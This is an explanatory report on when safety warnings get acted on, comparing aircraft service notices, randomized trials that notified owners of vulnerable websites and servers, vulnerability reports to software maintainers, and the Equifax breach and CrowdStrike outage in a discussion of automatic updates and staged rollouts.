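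By 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). More than 98% were ready within three days. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It kept the original requirements, allowed airlines to install other suitable versions of the computer, and required changes to flight manuals.

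### Why airlines acted on one warning and not the other

| | 737 MAX alert | MD-11 bearing | A320 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None until after the October 2018 crash | Service letters in 2008 and 2011 | Urgent message and emergency directives on the same day |
| Manufacturer's view of the danger | Not critical to safety | Would not endanger a flight | Could overstress the airframe |
| Legal duty to act | None | None before the crash | Fix before further flight |
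| Work involved | Software update | Hard to inspect without removing the engine | About three hours |
| Response | Airlines had nothing to act on | UPS revised its manual but not its inspection schedule | More than 98% modified in three days |

UPS received and reviewed the letters about the bearings, so poor delivery cannot explain why it did so little. The content and grade of the letters are a better explanation. An airline sees only its own fleet, while the manufacturer collects reports from many operators, so airlines have good reason to rely on the manufacturer's judgement.

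A rough calculation with invented costs shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a detailed inspection costs $50,000 per aircraft, or $1.3 million for a fleet of 26, and a crash costs $1 billion. Suppose also that three of the aircraft have split bearings, as UPS found when it inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash. If each split bearing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, the expected loss is $3 million and the inspections are worth the money. They would break even if the chance were about 1 in 2,300. An airline that accepts the manufacturer's assurance that there is no danger puts the chance at zero, so it sees no reason to inspect.

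Events after the crash also suggest that knowing about the danger matters a great deal. UPS grounded its MD-11s three days after the accident, and the FAA grounded all those in the United States the next day, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB probes why a UPS jet lost an engine and crashed*. UPS acted before it had a legal duty to. The FAA's order, which also covered the related DC-10 according to Airways, ensured that other operators did the same. UPS retired its fleet, while FedEx resumed MD-11 flights in May 2026 under a plan that requires operators to replace the bearings every 4,000 flights.

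A legal duty is most useful when an operator doubts the warning or finds the repair expensive. The Cessna owner could legally ignore a bulletin marked "mandatory", whereas airlines had to fix an affected A320 before carrying passengers in it. But Airbus and the regulators acted on the same day, so the A320 figures cannot show how many airlines would have complied with the manufacturer's message alone.

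The repairs also differed greatly in difficulty, which weakens any comparison between the MD-11 and the A320. According to ch-aviation (2025), newer A320s needed only a software change that took at most a few hours and could be done between flights, while older ones needed new hardware. The MD-11's bearings sit deep inside the pylon, and problems are hard to spot without removing the engine. Even an urgent notice with legal force would probably have taken much longer to carry out on the MD-11.

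A more serious complication is that Boeing misjudged the danger: Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged that they did not realise a failed bearing could cause the lugs to break. The FAA had no grounds for a directive as long as it believed the mount was safe. The low grade and the lack of a legal duty both resulted from that mistake, so we cannot tell from this case what a higher grade alone would have achieved.

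Like El Faro, the three cases are well known because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often a low grade leads to harm.

Manufacturers could still make low-graded notices safer by including the evidence behind the grade. Boeing could have told operators in a few sentences that two lugs had bent and one had cracked, and that its conclusion depended on the second lug holding. An airline that later found a damaged lug would then have had a reason to question the conclusion.

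They could also review the grade whenever an operator reports a new failure. Boeing treated a 2008 failure on a UPS aircraft as an extension of the 2007 case, as its agreement with the FAA then allowed. Today similar failures would be treated as separate cases, and several cases could prompt the FAA to start its own review. But the new arrangement still depends on operators reporting what they find. The last known bearing failure before the crash was on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, and neither Boeing nor the FAA received a report of it.

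## Does contacting the owners of vulnerable computer systems get them fixed?

Warning owners gets more systems fixed, but usually not many more. Since 2014, researchers have scanned the internet for vulnerable websites and servers, warned a randomly chosen group of owners, and left the others unwarned for a few weeks. The unwarned group shows how many owners would have fixed the problem anyway. Most of the email campaigns raised the share of systems fixed by 2 to 13 percentage points. One campaign that used letters and legal arguments as well as email raised it by 47 points.

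Unlike aircraft manufacturers, these researchers started with only a list of websites or machines. They had to find out who was responsible for each one and convince that person the warning was genuine. Even then, the recipient might not be able to fix the fault.

### Heartbleed and the trials that followed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014 and got heavy press coverage. On 24 April, researchers scanned the internet and still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They left out embedded devices, which owners probably had no way to patch, and the machines of two organisations that did not manage them directly. That left 212,805 machines, for which public records gave 4,648 contact addresses.

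The researchers emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the second half, who had not yet been emailed. Fixing a single machine counted as having begun, so the share of machines fixed may have been lower. The second half caught up after getting the email, and both halves levelled off at around 57%. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of such campaigns, gives 57% as the result, but many of those contacts would have patched without an email.

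Seventeen of the contacts answered a survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed. They most often said that machines were still vulnerable because their own scans must have missed them or because they did not control the machines directly. For contacts who had missed machines, the useful part of the email was the list of machines still vulnerable.

Later trials dealt with less famous faults. *Hey You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a month-long trial in which researchers sent warnings about 35,832 websites and left about 9,000 as a control group. Nearly all the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. By the end of the trial, owners had fixed 25.8% of the warned WordPress sites and 23.3% of the unwarned ones. A smaller set of sites had previously unreported flaws in their own scripts. Owners fixed 12.6% of the warned sites in this set and about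 2% of the unwarned ones. These rates were probably lower because no ready-made update existed and owners had no other way to learn of the problem.

Another trial that year covered industrial control systems, badly configured firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood other machines with traffic. Emailing the network's listed contact with full details worked best, raising the share of contacts who took action by 11 percentage points. Sending a second email made no difference.

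In *Make Notifications Great Again*, Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017) studied email warnings to operators of faulty name servers. Name servers direct web and email traffic to the right machines, and the fault let anyone on the internet change those directions. Within 19 days, 14% to 18% of the operators reached by email had fixed the fault, compared with 5% of operators who were not warned. Some of the emails linked to a website where operators could safely demonstrate the attack on their own server, but few visited it and the link did not measurably increase repairs.

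*Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, reports a six-week trial in early 2017 that covered more than 24,000 websites and included two reminders. Some sites had accidentally exposed the repository holding their source code, which can contain passwords. Owners fixed 24% of these sites when warned and 13% when not. For outdated WordPress sites, the fix rate was 16% to 18%, depending on the style of email, compared with 14% in the control group, and only one of the six styles improved the rate by more than chance could explain. The researchers suspected that automatic updates had already repaired the better-kept WordPress sites, leaving mainly neglected ones.

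### Where the warnings were lost

One group of emails in the 2017 trial contained a logo that loaded from the researchers' server, so they could see when someone had opened the message. Each email also linked to a detailed report. The researchers could therefore track a warning from delivery to repair.

| Step | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Websites warned | 1,548 | 2,370 |
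| Somebody opened the email | 490 (32%) | 642 (27%) |
| Of those, somebody opened the report | 129 (26%) | 96 (15%) |
| Of those, the owner fixed the fault | 96 (74%) | 32 (33%) |

The first step depends mostly on reaching the right person, the second largely on whether that person believes the warning and cares about it, and the third largely on whether they have the means to fix the fault. The two kinds of site did about equally well at the first step but differed far more at the third, where WordPress owners who had read the full report still left two-thirds of the faults unfixed.

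If somebody had opened every email and the later percentages had stayed the same, the share of exposed sites passing through all the steps would have risen from 6% to about 20%, which would still have left most sites unfixed. This calculation is rough because some email programs block images, so more people may have opened the emails than the researchers could detect. Owners also fixed 24% of the exposed sites after opening only the email, so the short message was enough for some of them.

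### Why so many emails never arrived

Under internet standards, organisations should keep certain addresses for reporting problems, such as "abuse@" or "security@" followed by their domain name, but many do not. In the first round of the 2017 website trial, 85% of emails to "security@" addresses and 62% of those to "info@" addresses bounced.

Cetin and colleagues had similar trouble. Of the 5,051 emails they sent, 55.8% bounced, and the rate depended heavily on where the address came from:

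| Source of address | Share that bounced |
|---|---|
| Contact listed in the name server's own records | About 69% |
| Standard "abuse@" address, tried after a first bounce | 82% to 89% |
| Owner of the domain name, mostly from public registration records | About 40% |
| Operator of the network, from public records | About 9% |

Their repair results exclude operators the emails didn't reach. In one group, the emails reached 267 of 669 operators, and about 49 of those 267 fixed their servers (the 18% quoted above). If the other 402 fixed theirs at the same rate as the control group, the rate for the whole group would be about 10%. That is still double the control rate, but the gain falls from 13 points to 5. The operators with working addresses may also have been more careful than the others, in which case the 18% partly reflects that care rather than the effect of the emails.

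Operators of the faulty servers were somewhat more likely to fix the problem when the researchers wrote to them directly than when the researchers went through the network operator or the owner of the domain name. Network operators were the easiest to reach, as messages to them rarely bounced.

An email that does not bounce may still end up in a spam folder. Stock and colleagues found that the logo in their notification emails loaded for only 10% of the exposed sites whose email went to Google's servers, compared with 37% to 45% for other providers. Google's spam filter is the likely reason, and it had a large effect on the campaign because Google handled nearly a third of the emails sent to working addresses.

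Collecting addresses by hand prevents most bounces. In two German trials led by Max Maass, researchers took addresses from the contact page that German law requires of almost all websites. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) reports that in one trial only 1% to 2% of the emails bounced, though the researchers found no address for 7% to 9% of the owners they meant to email. In the larger trial, collecting addresses took about 75 seconds for each of nearly 8,000 websites, or at least 166 hours in total. Elsewhere, this may not be possible for many websites, since about half of those that Stock and colleagues checked by hand gave no email address.

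A correct address does not guarantee an answer. Stock and colleagues looked up new contacts for websites that had ignored their automated emails. They emailed 91 of these sites at addresses taken from the sites, and nobody opened a report. Letters and phone calls did better, though the sample was small. About a quarter of the 50 owners of exposed sites contacted by letter or phone opened the report. The researchers spent about 60 hours looking up contacts and notifying 364 sites, and more than a quarter of their letters were returned.

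### Letters, senders and legal threats

The first German trial, in June 2018, compared letters with emails. It involved 1,359 website owners. Most of the websites had pages that revealed details of the server's software and settings, and a few exposed whole databases. The researchers sent no warning to 304 of the owners and one message to each of the others, then checked the sites every night for a month. Letters raised the share of sites fixed by up to 25 percentage points compared with emails.

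Half of the messages also described how an attacker could exploit the fault. The researchers expected this to encourage repairs, but it sometimes reduced them, and they could not say why. This is a guess, but a stranger's detailed account of an attack may look like a scam or a threat.

It is also unclear how much of the letters' advantage over emails came from more of them arriving and how much from people trusting them more. The researchers confirmed that 32% of the basic letters and 25% of the basic emails had reached someone, but they could not tell for most of the rest. The seven-point difference seems too small to explain a gain of up to 25 points, so trust probably played some part.

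Respondents to the survey by Stock and colleagues often mentioned trust. Fourteen said they did not know the sender or that it lacked an established reputation. Some took the link in the email for a phishing attempt, and others had to search for the researchers online before they believed them. This checking resembles the milling that follows disaster warnings. However, an earlier trial found that the sender's reputation made no difference to how many sites were fixed, so the evidence conflicts.

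The second German trial, *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020), varied the sender and the argument as well as the medium. It covered websites that used Google Analytics, which counts visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled that leaving this setting off broke data protection law. The 4,594 owners in the trial got either no message, or a letter or email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. Each message described the problem as a privacy issue, a breach of the law, or a breach that could lead to a fine.

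After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the warned owners had fixed the setting, against 9.2% of the unwarned. The rate was highest for legal letters from the law group, at 76.3%, and lowest for emails from the computer scientists that mentioned only privacy, at 33.9%. These messages differed in medium, sender and argument, so the 42-point gap does not measure the effect of any one of them. The researchers also mistakenly mentioned fines in every reminder letter from the law group, which may have raised some of its results.

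The fix rate in even the worst group was about 25 percentage points higher than among unwarned owners, a larger gain than in any of the earlier email campaigns. Several things probably helped. The researchers had collected the addresses by hand, offered support by phone and email, and linked to a tool that let owners check whether they had fixed the setting. The fix was easy and could not break other parts of the website. Many owners also knew that a competitor could send them a formal legal warning and charge them for it. In a survey afterwards, 19.5% of respondents said they had not known that their site used Google Analytics, so they would have had no reason to look up advice about it.

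These results may overstate what a security warning can achieve. The researchers chose a legal problem because it applied equally to every site in the trial, and they excluded public bodies, which did not face the fines. The owner of a website with a security flaw may see no comparable penalty for ignoring it.

### When the notice goes to a hosting company

Warnings sent to hosting companies can go unread, even though these companies own the servers that many small websites run on and have published addresses and technical staff. In the 2016 website trial, the five hosting companies with the most affected sites were responsible for 2,082 of them and opened none of the reports.

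Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries to find out what happens to security notices. Most said they dealt with them routinely. They maintained their own servers and removed phishing pages and malware, but regarded fixing flaws in a customer's website as the customer's job. Hosting fees are low and attackers break into customers' sites every day, so the companies have little reason to spend an hour on each case. How a notice was handled often depended on which employee read it.

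The companies blamed careless website owners, while earlier research found that owners often undervalue their sites or lack security skills. A notice can therefore reach a company that has the skills but doesn't feel responsible, while its customer, the website owner who is responsible, never hears of it or doesn't know what to do. The interviews show how this happens but not how often. The 24 participants agreed to talk about security, and nine were recruited through personal contacts, so they may handle notices better than most.

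Owners who receive a notice may decide not to fix the fault. Stock and colleagues wrote to 360 owners who had opened the report on their WordPress site but not fixed it, and got 15 replies. Six saw no need, in some cases because they were about to stop using WordPress. Others feared an update would break add-on software, or said they were not responsible for the site's content. Owners who fixed the fault had last updated their site's content 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those who did not, so some of the other sites probably went unfixed because they were neglected.

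### Do the gains last?

The table compares warned and unwarned owners at the end of each comparison.

| Fault | Time after warning | Fixed when warned | Fixed when not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (at least one machine fixed) | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Outdated WordPress, 2016 | About a month | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Flaws in sites' own scripts, 2016 | About a month | 12.6% | 2% |
| Faulty name servers | 19 days | 14–18% of those reached | 5% |
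| Exposed source code, 2017 | Six weeks | 24% | 13% |
| Outdated WordPress, 2017 | Six weeks | 16–18% | 14% |
| Google Analytics setting | Two months | 56.6% | 9.2% |

The gains lasted until the end of the trials, but most of them came early. In the 2016 WordPress trial, the warned groups gained most of their lead in the first week, and after that the warned and unwarned groups fixed their sites at about the same pace. In the 2017 trial on exposed source code, the lead was 7 percentage points after two weeks and 11 after four, following a first reminder, and a second reminder did not increase it.

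Warned owners' lead matters less if unwarned owners soon catch up. In the 2016 trial, unwarned owners were fixing about 0.7% of the WordPress sites a day, so a 2.5-point lead put warned owners only three or four days ahead. In the Google Analytics trial, unwarned owners fixed 9.2% in two months. At that pace, they would have needed about ten more months to reach the warned owners' 56.6%. Notices therefore help most when owners would otherwise be unlikely to discover the problem.

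None of the studies compared warned owners with a control group for longer than about two months. Leaving the control group exposed would have been wrong, so the researchers usually warned those owners at the end and could not measure the effect after a year.

A repair may not last. Google detected about 760,000 website hijackings in the year to June 2015. Attackers hijacked more than 12% of the cleaned-up sites again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the visible damage but not the weakness that had let the attackers in.

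### Reports to the people who write the software

Owners can't install a repair until someone has written it. Researchers who find a new flaw report it to the program's maintainers, the people or companies who look after its code. These reports have become much more common as AI systems have become able to find flaws. In *SoK*, a review published in November, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 newly catalogued vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

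The review also compares how many reports led to a fix in several programmes:

| How the report reached the maintainers | Programme | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| As part of their normal work | OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service | 71% within 90 days |
| Selected reports from outside | Google's Project Zero | 93% |
| | Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 58% |
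| Reports sent in bulk from outside | syzbot, an automated tester | 26% within 90 days |
| | Patch the Planet | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 5% |
| | XBOW, an AI agent | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that arrived in bulk, against 58% to 94% of the selected ones. The low share is not new, since syzbot's figures cover 2019 to 2023. However, the reports were not assigned at random, and the programmes differ in the software they examine and in the severity and accuracy of their reports. Some of the bulk reports were also recent, so maintainers may yet fix more of them.

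Suppliers who look for flaws in their own code seem to do much better. Three shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate after scanning their products with AI. Suppliers can confirm a flaw, write the fix and release it without having to convince anyone outside. But the figures cover only the fixes shipped, not the flaws left unfixed, so they don't give a percentage to compare with the others.

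Maintainers also have trouble knowing which reports to believe. The share of reports that turn out to be real ranges from about 5% in 2025 at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to 97% at wolfSSL, which makes encryption software. A maintainer who finds one real flaw in 20 reports has good reason to give the next batch less attention. Lbath and colleagues suggest that finders send only reports they have confirmed, each with a proposed fix, but no trial has tested this advice.

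The surge in reports has not clearly slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to suppliers, gives them 120 days to respond. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter was slower, at 148 days, but covers only 28 repairs over six weeks. Google's Chrome browser team was faster, fixing reports from outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and those that credited an AI system in 16 to 26 days.

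These medians cover only the flaws that suppliers fixed. A programme that fixed one reported flaw in ten within a month and never fixed the rest would have a short median repair time, so the number of unfixed flaws could be growing even though the medians are steady.

### Customers whom a supplier already knows

The website trials tested messages from strangers. A software supplier writing to its paying customers should get better results, because it usually has a working address, a familiar name and a contract, and it can often provide the fix as well.

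In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose equipment attackers could misuse. The provider quarantined some of them, restricting their connection until they fixed the fault, and only emailed others. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 86.6% of the quarantined customers fixed it, as did 75.1% of those who got only an email. Both figures are far above the usual result for an email from a stranger. But they include any customers who would have fixed the fault anyway, so they can't be compared directly with the gains in the other trials.

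Google's experience with hijacked websites also suggests that direct contact helps. Google sent a direct message to owners who had registered with its free service for website managers, and more than 75% of them cleaned up their sites. When Google only added a warning to its search results, 43% of sites were cleaned up. However, owners who chose to register were probably more attentive to begin with, and Google had a registered contact in only 22% to 32% of cases.

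Other differences could make customers slower than website owners. Most of the trials involved faults that one person could repair in a few minutes, whereas a company may have to test an update and interrupt its business to install it. Customers can also easily miss a security notice among the supplier's invoices, newsletters and offers. The address on file may belong to the purchasing department. A notice that has to pass through a reseller or web agency can stall there, as it does at a hosting company.

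The trials are a better guide to warning users the supplier does not know, such as people who download free software, including AI models, and run it on servers open to the internet. Anyone who wants to warn these users first has to work out whom to write to, as these researchers did.

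## Should software suppliers send a warning or send the fix itself?

Suppliers should usually send the fix, provided they release it in stages and can withdraw it. A warning leaves recipients to find the affected software, get the fix and install it, which often takes months. An automatic update removes most of that work, but a faulty one can break every machine that installs it. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. Some people still need a warning when the fix arrives automatically, because they have to do part of the work themselves.

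### From a web page to an automatic update

Suppose a supplier finds a flaw in version 2.3 of a program and repairs it in version 2.4. The table lists six ways to move users to the new version, starting with the one that leaves them the most work.

| Method | What the recipient still has to do | Where it tends to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Web page of security advisories | Remember to look, find the right entry, install the fix | Nobody looks |
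| Machine-readable feed | Keep an accurate list of their software, install the fix | Names or version numbers don't match |
| Email list | Read the email, decide whether it applies, pass it on, install the fix | Old addresses and crowded inboxes |
| Alert in the developer's tools | Make and test the change | The alert waits for someone to check the advisory |
| Proposed code change | Test and accept the change | Nobody accepts it |
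| Automatic update | Usually nothing, or a restart | Machines are offline or have updates switched off |

Each advisory in a machine-readable feed has separate fields for the name of the software, the affected versions and the fixed version. The customer runs a program that fetches the feed every few hours and compares it with a list of the customer's installed software. The program reports a match if an affected version is on the list, which makes this a form of push delivery.

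The comparison depends on exact names. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) gives the example of an advisory about "foo", which could mean any of several unrelated packages (ready-made code that other programs use) in different programming languages. If the advisory has the wrong name, people who use the affected package may never hear about it. Some projects also publish the same code as several packages, and an advisory that lists only one of them won't reach users of the others.

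GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, runs a tool called Dependabot. Dependabot alerts tell developers that their project uses a package with a known flaw. Its security updates also propose a code change that moves the project to the fixed version, so a developer only has to test and accept it. Developers can also turn on version updates, which propose a change whenever a package has a new release, even if the release doesn't fix a flaw.

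### The out-of-date list at Equifax

According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), the US credit reporting company Equifax received a notice from the US government's computer emergency team in March 2017 about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free package for building web applications. The flaw let attackers run commands on a server. Equifax circulated the notice to its system administrators, but its recipient list was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix did not get the notice. Equifax also scanned its network a week after the flaw became public, but the scan missed the flaw on a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records.

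Outsiders had already found the flaw by scanning Equifax's systems on 10 March, two days after the emergency team publicised it. They then broke into the website and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. The theft began on 13 May and went on for about 76 days before Equifax discovered it. It exposed personal information about at least 145.5 million people.

Equifax therefore had about two days to prevent the first break-in, but 66 days before anyone began stealing data. Even a slow response would probably have come before the theft began. The emergency team could not have known that anything was wrong, because its notice had arrived. An alert attached to the website's code would not have depended on the mailing list, though somebody would still have needed to be looking after that code.

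The mailing list was only one of several failures. An expired certificate had stopped a security device from inspecting encrypted traffic, which helped the attackers go unnoticed. One database also contained unencrypted passwords for other databases. The GAO relied on Equifax's documents and statements from its officials, and did not assess the company's security itself.

### Do alerts and proposed changes speed up repairs?

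Apache Struts is written in Java, and many Java projects take longer than 66 days to install a fix. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 known flaws in Java packages to the projects that used those packages. They could date the move to a fixed version in 1,677 cases across 742 projects. The median delay after the fixed version came out was 85.6 days, but the delay varied greatly with how the project used Dependabot at the time.

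| Dependabot use when the project adopted the fix | Cases | Median delay | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Projects that used automation had shorter delays, but this design can't show that automation caused them. Nobody assigned Dependabot to projects at random, and developers who set up version updates might have updated quickly anyway. The groups may also differ in age, since Dependabot did not exist before 2017. The researchers also relied on public traces to infer which features each project used, and those traces do not show alerts or other companies' tools.

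The medians also leave out the worst cases, the projects that never updated. The researchers found 44,450 pairings of a flaw with a project that depended on the flawed package, and could date a repair in fewer than 4%.

Still, automation plausibly saves some time, because most of the delay came before anyone proposed an update. In one of the two most common sequences of events, the proposal or a related discussion appeared a median of 105 days after the flaw entered the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and developers made the change a median of 0 days later. In the other, the medians were 57.5 and 6 days. A tool that proposes the update as soon as a new version comes out removes most of the first wait. In a sample the researchers read, projects adopted fixes proposed by bots a median of 9 days after release, compared with 89 days for fixes proposed by developers.

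Few developers seem to have been responding to a warning, since only 12 of the 171 proposals and discussions in the sample mentioned the flaw. The fix usually arrived in a routine update, which suggests a supplier may achieve more by making updates easy to accept than by writing a better warning.

However, version updates propose every new release, and most releases have nothing to do with security. Dependabot's default settings can flood a project with proposals, according to GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced*. This risks alert overload. Even with version updates, nearly a third of cases took more than 90 days.

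### Six weeks before the alert goes out

Dependabot alerts have recently become much slower because GitHub's reviewers must confirm which package and versions an advisory affects before it can trigger alerts. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub had reviewed 8.2% of the 288,604 advisories in its database by August 2025. The share is low mainly because the database also lists flaws in many kinds of software that GitHub doesn't cover, rather than because of a backlog.

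Advisories were reviewed much sooner when a project's own maintainers had published them on GitHub. The median time from the release of the fix to the review was 2 days for these advisories and 28 days for those from the National Vulnerability Database. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, so users still waiting for an alert may be at greater risk than before the fix came out.

In 2026 the number of reports rose sharply. Maintainers were publishing about 650 advisories a week on GitHub in January and more than 5,000 by May. GitHub reviewed and published 1,560 that month, more than five times its usual output, and still fell behind. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, measured how long maintainers' advisories had waited by the time GitHub added them to its reviewed database:

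| Month added in 2026 | Median wait |
|---|---|
| January | 0.4 days |
| May | 5.7 days |
| July | 29.3 days |
| September | 41.4 days |

These medians cover only the advisories that GitHub had finished reviewing, not those still in the queue. In the same study, advisories for fixes that developers had credited partly to AI coding agents were not reviewed any faster. Writing fixes faster doesn't make alerts arrive sooner if the delay is in the review.

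The researchers' earlier paper helps explain why the wait can grow so suddenly. It models the review stage as a single queue:

*average wait in days = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − advisories arriving per day)*

The advisories in their sample arrived at 3.413 a day. The researchers set the capacity at 3.433 reviews a day to match an observed average wait of about 50 days from fix to review. Adding 1% to that capacity would cut the average wait to about 18 days, while a 0.6% rise in arrivals would use up all the spare capacity and the queue would keep growing. The real process is more flexible, since GitHub increased its output fivefold when it had to. But the formula shows why a review team that is almost fully occupied can't absorb even a small increase in advisories.

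GitHub argues that publishing advisories without checking them would produce many false alerts, which could do more harm than the delay. That argument was easy to accept when the check took half a day, but it is much harder to accept when the check takes six weeks, especially for a flaw that attackers are already using. GitHub says it prioritizes critical issues, although Segal and colleagues found that reviews went roughly in order of publication. Maintainers can help by giving exact package names and version numbers, because a reviewer can check a complete advisory in a few minutes.

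Version updates avoid this queue because the new release, rather than the advisory, triggers them. The Java study builds on a dataset published in 2023, so the delays it measured probably predate the backlog. Projects that rely on alerts or security updates may now be further behind those with version updates than they were in the study.

### The update that CrowdStrike sent to everyone

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. It starts while Windows is still loading and runs in the most privileged part of the system, so a serious error in it can crash the computer. CrowdStrike sent two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to the company's staff and then to volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing suspicious behaviour went to all customers at once, so that Falcon could respond quickly to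 new threats.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these small files at 04:09 UTC. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the file required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier files and tests had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

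CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many that had crashed could not start up and fetch the correction. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon to be back online.

Customers who had deliberately stayed a version behind were not protected, because their choice did not apply to the small files. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that these files had not gone through the same tests and reviews as new versions of the program. The customers suffered most of the harm from the mistake, though they had no say in when to install the file.

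CrowdStrike also didn't need to send the file so quickly. It was using the file to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and customers would have lost little protection if it had waited a few hours.

### Staging, deferral and rollback

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its small files after the outage. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its Windows partner programme to use it, according to the company's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). A Microsoft executive told CRN in *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a company that can't meet the requirements loses its access as a partner.

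Releasing a fix in stages means most machines get it later. Suppose a supplier has a million customers' computers to update. It sends the fix to 1% of them at once, to another 9% after 6 hours, and to the remaining 90% after 24 hours. The average wait is about 22 hours (0.09 × 6 + 0.90 × 24). If the update is faulty and the supplier notices within 6 hours, the fault reaches 10,000 computers instead of a million.

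Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely a fault is and how active attackers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in 1,000 is faulty, each crashed computer costs $500 and each break-in costs $5,000. Sending the update to all million computers at once has an expected crash cost of $500,000, against $5,000 with staging. The $495,000 saved equals the cost of 99 break-ins, so staging is better unless the delay causes more than 99 extra break-ins.

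Suppliers can adjust the speed of a rollout to suit the threat. Outsiders were scanning Equifax within two days, so a two-week rollout would have left most machines exposed when the scanning began, while one lasting a few hours would not. A short first stage is enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers soon after they received the file, but it may miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month or on unusual equipment.

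Deferral lets the customer decide when to install an update. A hospital can test it on a few computers first or wait until a quiet night. Microsoft released its monthly Windows security update on January 13, 2026, and by January 17 it had to issue a second update because of problems with some applications and features. In its *Windows message center*, Microsoft told customers who used the affected features and had not yet installed the first update to install the second one instead. Those customers avoided the problems but spent four more days without that month's security fixes.

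Waiting to see whether an update causes trouble also works only if other customers install it sooner. Suppliers can limit how long customers go without a fix by installing it automatically after a deadline. They can also remove some of the reasons for waiting. In 2026 Microsoft turned on hotpatching, which installs many security fixes without a restart, by default for organisations that use its Windows Autopatch service.

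Rollback returns a machine to the previous version. It causes no delay if nothing goes wrong, but undoing a security fix reopens the flaw until the supplier produces a better fix, which could take days or weeks. Rollback also works only on machines that can still receive instructions. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft (2024) announced a recovery feature that lets administrators send repairs remotely to a computer that can't start.

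For most security fixes, automatic installation within a day or so seems the best default, or sooner if attacks have begun. Organisations with staff to test updates should be able to defer them for a limited time. They should be able to defer small data files as well as new versions of a program, since either can stop a computer from working.

### Who still needs a warning?

Some machines will not get the update because they are offline, have updates switched off or run a version that the supplier no longer maintains. The supplier can often tell which ones. CrowdStrike, for instance, could count how many computers running Falcon had come back online. It makes sense to write only to the owners of machines that did not get the update.

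People need a warning as well as the fix if attackers may have entered their systems before the fix arrived, because the fix does not remove an intruder or recover stolen data. If Equifax had installed the Struts fix in late March, it would still have needed to know that somebody could have broken in on or after 10 March. A useful warning covers when the exposure began, what signs of intrusion to look for and whether to change passwords.

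Some fixes also change how a system behaves, and administrators need advance warning of those. In January 2026 Microsoft began phasing in stricter settings for Kerberos, which Windows networks use to confirm who is logging in. An organisation with old equipment that relies on the weaker settings needs time to find and replace it before the later phases. Without a warning, the organisation might discover the problem only when staff couldn't log in.

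Companies that have built the software into their own products are the easiest to overlook. The supplier's automatic update may reach its direct customers but not the copies inside those products, and the supplier usually has no contact with the products' users. Only the company that made the product can send those users a new version, so it needs a warning that names the affected component and versions.

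Other customers rarely need an individual message. Release notes are enough for those who may still want to know what changed on their machines, particularly if something stops working. CrowdStrike now offers release notes for its small files, and customers can subscribe to receive each new set.

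## Who should be told first when a warning would also help attackers?

The people who can fix a flaw should usually hear about it first, then a few organisations that can protect many others, and then everybody else at the same time. A notice about a software flaw can show attackers where to look, so suppliers normally hold it back until they have a fix. Keeping it secret is harder when many organisations need time to prepare, because any of them may leak it. This approach also depends on somebody being able to write a fix, which is often not possible for AI models.

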